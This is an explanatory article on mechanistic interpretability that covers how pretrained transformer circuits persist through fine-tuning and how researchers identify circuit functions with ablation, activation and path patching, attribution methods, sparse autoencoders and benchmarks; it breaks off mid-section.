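# How circuits learned in pretraining persist through fine-tuning, and how their functions are identified

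## What is a pretrained circuit, and what does it mean for one to persist?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the network on a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining, to produce a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training of that model's weights, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. Post-training is the sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Each of these later stages adjusts the weights produced by the stage before it, so it starts with whatever mechanisms those weights already implement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, can often find parts of these mechanisms in the base model and then look for them in the fine-tuned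 one.

### Pretraining and the parts of a transformer

Text reaches the network as tokens, which may be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. In pretraining the network receives real text and puts a probability on each token given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the weights to make the corpus as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average loss

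$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i).$$

If the model assigns probability 0.5 to the actual next token, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum; at probability 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The loss has no separate term for grammar, names or arithmetic, so a component that helps with any of these usually formed because it lowered the overall loss.

The networks discussed here are transformers, and much research on their internals follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every token position, the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax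 function converts these scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can split the final score into a sum of contributions from individual components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full. Being able to split the score this way is a large part of why researchers can study a single component on its own.

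Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O,$$

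where $d_h$ is the size of the head and $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that maps the result back into the stream. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, while values and $W_O$ settle what arrives. These are separate pieces of machinery, so training can in principle change one and leave the other alone.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron as a pattern detector that adds more of its output vector the more closely the stream matches its pattern.

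Suppose a model reads the text "Ms Okafor waved, so Ms", with each word as one token. In an early layer, a head that always attends one position back copies information about the first "Ms" into the stream at "Okafor". In a later layer, a second head forms its query from the final "Ms" and its keys from the kind of information the first head copied. The query matches the key at "Okafor" because the token before it was also "Ms", so the second head puts most of its attention weight there. Its value and output matrices copy "Okafor" into the stream at the final position, and the unembedding turns the copy into a high score for "Okafor" as the next token. An MLP neuron that is active after titles might also raise the scores of all surnames a little.

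The second of these heads is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found the pair in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. They tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, and the heads still attended to the right places even though ordinary statistics about which token usually follows which are useless there. They also report that large models form many such heads.

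### How developers fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data to example prompts with the desired responses. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) points out that training on instructions still uses the language-modelling loss.

Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more probable; when the reward comes from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on people's preferences, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. They usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed reference copy. The ideal solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is

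$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right),$$

so that training reweights the answers the reference model already gives, and an answer to which it gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward $r$.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, reaches for the same solution without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Given a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, it minimises

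$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model sits inside the loss, which builds the tie to the starting point into the objective.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which parameters are trained, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. It keeps each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as its example. At that size, a square matrix has 16.8 million entries, but its update has only 65,536 trainable parameters. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

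### Features, circuits and checkpoints

A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this token follows a title". In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) formally define a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a layer's activations can take. They treat the network as a graph $G=(V,E)$ of nodes and weighted connections, and define a circuit as a subgraph $C=(V_C,E_C)$ that carries out one coherent computation. Less formally, a circuit is a small set of components and their connections that together account for the model's behaviour on a task. The two heads that complete "Okafor" form a circuit. If pretraining formed it and researchers still find it in the fine-tuned model, it is an inherited circuit.

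A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. Since developers keep the base model's checkpoint, researchers can run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the two component by component.

That comparison assumes that "the same component" is a meaningful unit, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reasons for caution. Individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. The fifth head of the third layer, for example, has the same position in both checkpoints, but researchers have to show whether it is the same component in any sense beyond its position.

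### Three claims in one word

Saying that a circuit "persists" through fine-tuning may mean that the same components have the largest effects on the task in the pretrained and fine-tuned models. It may instead mean that those components still produce the same outputs when given the same input. Or it may mean that the model's behaviour still depends on them and fails when researchers ablate them, which means removing their contribution.

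An invented example shows how much these can differ. In the base model, ablating either of the two heads from the earlier sentence, P (for previous token) or I (for induction), cuts the probability of "Okafor" from 0.9 to 0.1.

Suppose developers now fine-tune the model on match reports. P and I persist as the two highest-ranked components, but their computation has changed. P now copies from the whole preceding phrase, and I attends to any name inside a phrase that resembles the current one. Dozens of other components, each with a smaller effect than either head, now also favour surnames that already appear in the text. Ablating both P and I lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.9, so the model can still complete the name without them.

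Suppose instead that developers train the base model to withhold names. Components P and I may still produce exactly the same vectors as before on every input, while a later layer overrides them and the model prints "name withheld". Only their computation persists in this case, because ablating them does not change the answer and other components now rank highest.

Use can persist without the other two, though this is harder to picture because a model cannot depend on a head that has no effect on it. Suppose the fine-tuning data is full of names like "Ms Ada Okafor". P shifts to attending two positions back, I drops out, and three other heads take over the copying. Most of the important components are new and P computes something different, but the model still needs P, an inherited part of an otherwise different circuit, to complete the surname.

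The three claims need different evidence. Overlapping rankings support the claim about parts, and matching outputs support the claim about computation. To test the claim about use, researchers have to intervene, either by ablation or by activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Unchanged weights are not enough to establish any of the three claims. For example, LoRA leaves $W_0$ unchanged, but the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, which can behave quite differently from $W_0$ alone.

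### Where the question came from

Research on what survives further training began with image networks, before work on transformer circuits. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of the A network, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the result on B. When the copied layers were held fixed, the first two transferred almost perfectly and later ones did worse. With the most layers copied, accuracy was down 8% for these similar halves, compared with 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

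Transferring layers from A caused only part of the drop in performance. Networks that took their fixed layers from B and retrained the rest on B also got worse when they were split near the middle. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another in ways that retraining the upper layers alone could not recover. This is an early sign that circuits depend on the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

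Their oddest result came from letting the copied layers change too. Even after 450,000 iterations of training on B, networks that began with layers from A beat networks trained only on B by 1.6% on average. Control networks that trained on B for the same total time did not show the gain, so longer training does not explain it. Some effect of the first dataset persisted, but accuracy figures cannot show what it was or which of the three kinds of persistence was involved.

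Researchers began asking similar questions about language models with BERT, a 2018 transformer that developers pretrained mainly to fill in masked words and then fine-tuned for one task at a time. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared the attention patterns of its 144 heads before and after fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks. On all but one task, the last two layers changed most. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 78.6% accuracy when fine-tuned from pretrained weights, compared with 61.0% when fine-tuned from random weights.

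In pretrained BERT, two attention heads tended to link a word to the other participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to the person who is agitated. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each head in the fine-tuned models by making its attention uniform, and accuracy did not drop on any task. They inferred that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because they disabled the heads one at a time, and another part of the model could have compensated. They also measured these links only before fine-tuning, so the heads may no longer have made them afterwards.

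Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, tested whether linguistic information remained in BERT after fine-tuning. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict linguistic labels from the model's internal vectors, and found that most scores moved by only 0.5 to 2 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Which layers changed depended on the task. Fine-tuning on sentence inference changed mainly the top layers, and question answering left the first seven mostly unchanged, but training BERT to parse grammatical structure changed it from the fourth or fifth layer up. The changes were also larger on text like the fine-tuning data than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

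Earlier studies had shown that fine-tuned models sometimes relied on shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues therefore suggested that the linguistic information was still present but perhaps not always used in predictions. A probe cannot settle this, because it can recover information that the rest of the network does not use. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) similarly found that fine-tuning adjusted the model's representations but largely preserved their spatial arrangement. These studies all examined layers, representations or single heads in one family of small models, and none traced a whole circuit from one checkpoint to the next.

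A head can track meaning without affecting any answer, so we need to distinguish two senses of "function". A head's causal-role function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the model, and its historical function is the past effect that explains why training formed or kept it. Fine-tuning can end a head's causal-role function without changing its historical function.

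## How do researchers work out what a circuit does?

To find out what a head contributes now, researchers have to experiment on the model while it runs. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, they break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses. In circuit research, this usually means picking a task, writing a contrasting input, choosing a measure of success, and intervening on components to see which ones change that measure. The researcher then proposes a role for each important component and tries to disprove the proposal.

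The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still tested new methods on this circuit in 2025 and 2026.

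### The task, the contrast and the metric

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A simple algorithm solves all of them by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which returned to the same model and task, calls the task practical because its answer is a single token and so is easy to score, its sentences vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with.

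The contrasting input, usually called the corrupted prompt, resembles the original but removes or changes the information that the researcher wants to trace. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the opening clause the same. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and there is no longer a single right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that an experiment can detect only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. None of these contrasts would reveal a head that registers "a name comes next", because it behaves the same way in all of these sentences.

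Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with swapping in another name and found the two methods identified different heads. One head in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model answer. With noise, this attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head seemed to make the answer worse. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into unusual states, and they recommend swapping names instead.

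Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the softmax. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, a head that lowers the score of the repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do. By contrast, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, raising a score by 2 can increase the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

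The logit difference can mislead too. On a corrupted prompt the model usually favours the wrong name, so a patch that damages the model may lower that name's score and look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' scores separately.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the model needs it. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the output's usual level as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over three-name sentences built from the same template. This average preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name, but not which name it is.

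Activation patching takes the replacement from a single run on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which needs two prompts and three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and records the output. In the final run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda measure the effect as the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that the patch restores:

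$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, where the model favours "John". If patching one head raises the difference from −1 to 2, recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A negative recovery means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name.

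Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component's clean output is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score for "Prize" in response to the two words together.

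If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does bring it back, because the value saved from the clean run already reflects the head's output. Denoising therefore finds the neuron but misses the head, even though the neuron needed the head to produce that value. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. The pattern reverses when two heads can each supply the answer alone. Noising one of them then has little effect because the other still works, while denoising finds both.

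Ordinary patching also doesn't show how a component affects the answer. Every later layer receives the changed output, so a head might affect the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching changes a component's output only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues replaced what one head sent to a chosen set of receivers, without letting the change pass through other attention heads, and then recomputed everything after the receivers. This can show that one head influences another, and whether it does so through the second head's queries, keys or values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the idea into a method for stating and testing claims about which paths matter.

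### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct route to the final scores and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference, so these heads had been contributing to the right answer. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these had been working against the right answer.

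On average, 59% of the helpful heads' attention went to "Mary". To test whether these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position, passed it through the head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. The two harmful heads have the same attention pattern but lower the score of the name they attend to, so they were called negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when the prediction is wrong, but did not test this.

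Wang and colleagues then looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 act on the name movers' queries, and patching them moved attention from "Mary" back to the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, "John". They traced the inputs of these heads to earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

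| Head type | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | The first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Write that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | "went" | Provide the same information by another route |
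| S-inhibition heads | The last word | The second "John" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Varies from head to head | Copy "Mary" when the regular name movers are missing |

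Here the induction heads' output works as a pointer to the first "John", which differs from the copying that Elhage and colleagues found on repeated random sequences. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from the induction and duplicate token heads that pointed to the wrong position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. A head can therefore have different roles in different tasks, so its behavior on repeated sequences doesn't establish what it does in other text.

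Patching heads one at a time would have missed much of this. Zhang and Nanda tried it on the same model, with logit difference as their metric, and detected only one of the three name movers. All the heads they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they concluded that finding the rest takes path patching and careful inspection by hand. The choice of metric also affected which heads they found. With swapped names, they detected both negative name movers using logit difference, but only one using probability.

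### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Each role in the table is a hypothesis about one type of head. Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for the circuit as a whole. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit $C$.

A circuit $C$ is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model $M$, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so researchers often quote the circuit's faithfulness as 87%.

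A circuit can be faithful and still leave out something that the model uses. Suppose that two separate groups of heads can each find the name, and the researcher discovers only one of them. That group performs the task alone, so it passes. But if the researcher ablates it, the circuit has nothing left, while the full model carries on with the other group. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to stay similar under further damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

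$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are far too many subsets to check them all. With random subsets and with whole head types, Wang and colleagues found only small gaps. When they searched deliberately for bad cases, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so their circuit is not complete.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to earn its place. For each one there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

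$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The set $K$ is there because a head may matter only when another head that does the same work is absent. Every head in the circuit passed by changing the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the whole mechanism, particularly when the model contains heads that lower the correct answer's logit. Backup heads can also hide the importance of the heads they replace. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell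 by only 5%.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds "Mary" by excluding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John did not have this effect. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account on sentences they had not used to build it.

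### Searching a whole model

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, the connections along which one component's output reaches another component's input. Patching each edge separately takes a run of the model every time, which soon becomes too expensive in larger models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

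$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{v} L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. The loss here is the task metric with its sign reversed. If the activation changes by 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward runs and one backward run give the scores of all the edges at once.

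This estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean activation. Syed and colleagues compared the estimate with actual patching on a task about completing Python documentation and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimate can fail badly where the loss is flat around the clean activation but rises steeply further away. The gradient at the clean activation is then zero, so EAP scores the edge as unimportant, although corrupting it would sharply increase the loss.

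Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v} L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ steps were enough in their experiments. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG produced circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Neither method did well on the indirect-object task when they scored edges by logit difference. Faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

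Researchers also tested whether two circuits that share many components necessarily work alike. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Moderate overlap was therefore a poor predictor of whether one circuit could perform the other's task. It is similarly weak evidence that circuits in a base model and its fine-tuned version work alike.

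In 2025 researchers gained a common yardstick. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They express faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. Instead of judging one circuit, they compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of their two overall scores rewards circuits that perform well. The other measures how far $f$ strays from 1 in either direction, so it penalises a circuit that does better than the model because it leaves out the negative name movers.

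EAP-IG did best on average and sometimes beat the exact patching it approximates. On indirect objects in the small Qwen 2.5 model, the average distance from a perfect $f$ was 0.02 for EAP-IG, 0.49 for exact patching and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The exact method takes more compute, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Results were weaker on less artificial tasks. For Llama 3.1, the best distance was 0.01 on indirect objects but 0.18 on the harder school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition on the benchmark, in which entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

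A list of important edges does not explain what any of them do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) called this the major downside of automated discovery. Researchers have since begun using language-model agents to interpret circuits, but famous circuits are poor tests of these agents. An agent that can recall the published circuit might "discover" it without learning anything from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads of GPT-2 small, but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

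### From heads to learned features

Because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now look for better units by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a combination of directions from a large learned dictionary, with only a few of them active at a time. In a common form,

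$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The squared term keeps the reconstruction $\hat a$ close to the original, and the other term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ gives its direction.

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. A feature that is active on "Ms", "Dr" and "Sir" might get the label "titles". The label records a correlation in the texts searched, and the feature might also respond to short capitalised words that those texts did not include. The label also does not show whether the rest of the model uses the feature. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) class sparse autoencoders as a correlational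 method and say that interventions are needed to connect their features to behaviour.

The MIB results give another reason for caution. In part of the benchmark, researchers first name a variable that the model might compute, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list, and a method has to find the features that carry it. They then swap those features between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as it should if the features carry the variable. For answer position in Gemma 2, average accuracy across layers was 51% with sparse-autoencoder features, 63% with ordinary neurons, and 77% with directions trained specifically to match the variable. In two-digit addition, no method found good evidence of a "carry the one" variable, and the models may not compute one.

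This comparison somewhat favours methods that start from a hypothesis about which variable to find. An autoencoder learns its dictionary without one, so it can turn up a variable that nobody had proposed. Still, the benchmark undermines the assumption that features from a sparse dictionary are automatically better units than neurons.

Attribution graphs use learned features to trace a computation from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, introduced them with experiments on an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that uses sparse features to predict the MLPs' outputs. As rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation for the given prompt. With these fixed, each feature affects later features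 linearly, so its direct contribution to each is a single number.

*circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, builds the graph from active features, input tokens, possible next tokens and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The arrows show the direction of influence, but only in the replacement model on one prompt. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic also used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages.

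Graphs that hold attention fixed don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change which tokens the name movers attend to, so such a graph could show "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence but not why "Mary" moved rather than "John". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the result to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

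### One checkpoint, chosen inputs

Patching results apply only to the prompts the researcher chose. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these results support no claim about the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompts, so a head with no effect on sentences about Mary and John may be essential for something else. For example, when Wang and colleagues gave the model trick sentences, its S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The heads never did this on the original data, and the analysis does not cover it.

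These interventions also run on a single checkpoint. They measure a component's causal-role function there, so two models with very different training histories could give identical results. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also examined training history. In three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it mean-ablated each head at a late checkpoint and selected the one whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name over the repeated one. In all three models, that head attended to the repeated name and lowered its score. Learning when the head began to do this required following it back through earlier checkpoints, which showed that the suppression developed only after the model had started to copy the repeated name.

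## How far can an assigned function be trusted?

Circuit research typically ends in a claim such as "head 9.9 copies the name it attends to". Even if such a claim fits all the evidence, other explanations may fit equally well, or the tests may have missed some components. The risk of error is greater when researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, because a weakness in the method can then be mistaken for a change in the model.

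### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. A language model has too many possible circuits to check, so they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs A and B is on. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and returns true if it finds either. Both algorithms give the same outputs, so an explanation has to identify which one the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

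Méloux and colleagues ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as the gates assigned to later neurons are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

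They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate value computed on one input with the value from another, in both the algorithm and the matching neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network then gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

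As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The search from circuits did not find exactly one explanation in any network.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons count as incompatible. The task is also unusually simple. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model has to compute far more with its weights, which may reduce the number of possible explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the full enumeration on a language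 model, so we don't know how many competing explanations a published circuit has.

One pragmatic reply is that a researcher may not need to choose between two explanations that predict the network's behaviour equally well and are equally useful for controlling it. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

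The reply works well for a single model, but less well for comparing two. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version contain the same 85 circuits, and a search returns one of them in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. It would look as though fine-tuning had rewired the network, even though the circuits were the same. Researchers can catch this error by running each circuit in the other model. Here both circuits would work in both models, so the apparent difference would come from the search.

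### Causes that single ablations miss

Ablation and patching rely on the idea that an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed it in 1973. Lewis later noted that something can be a cause without passing this test. Mueller argues that interpretability research shares the test's limitations.

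One of them concerns effects with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose heads A and B can each find the right name, and a later component passes on whichever signal is stronger. If $a$ and $b$ are the two signals, the logit difference is

$$y = 3\max(a,b).$$

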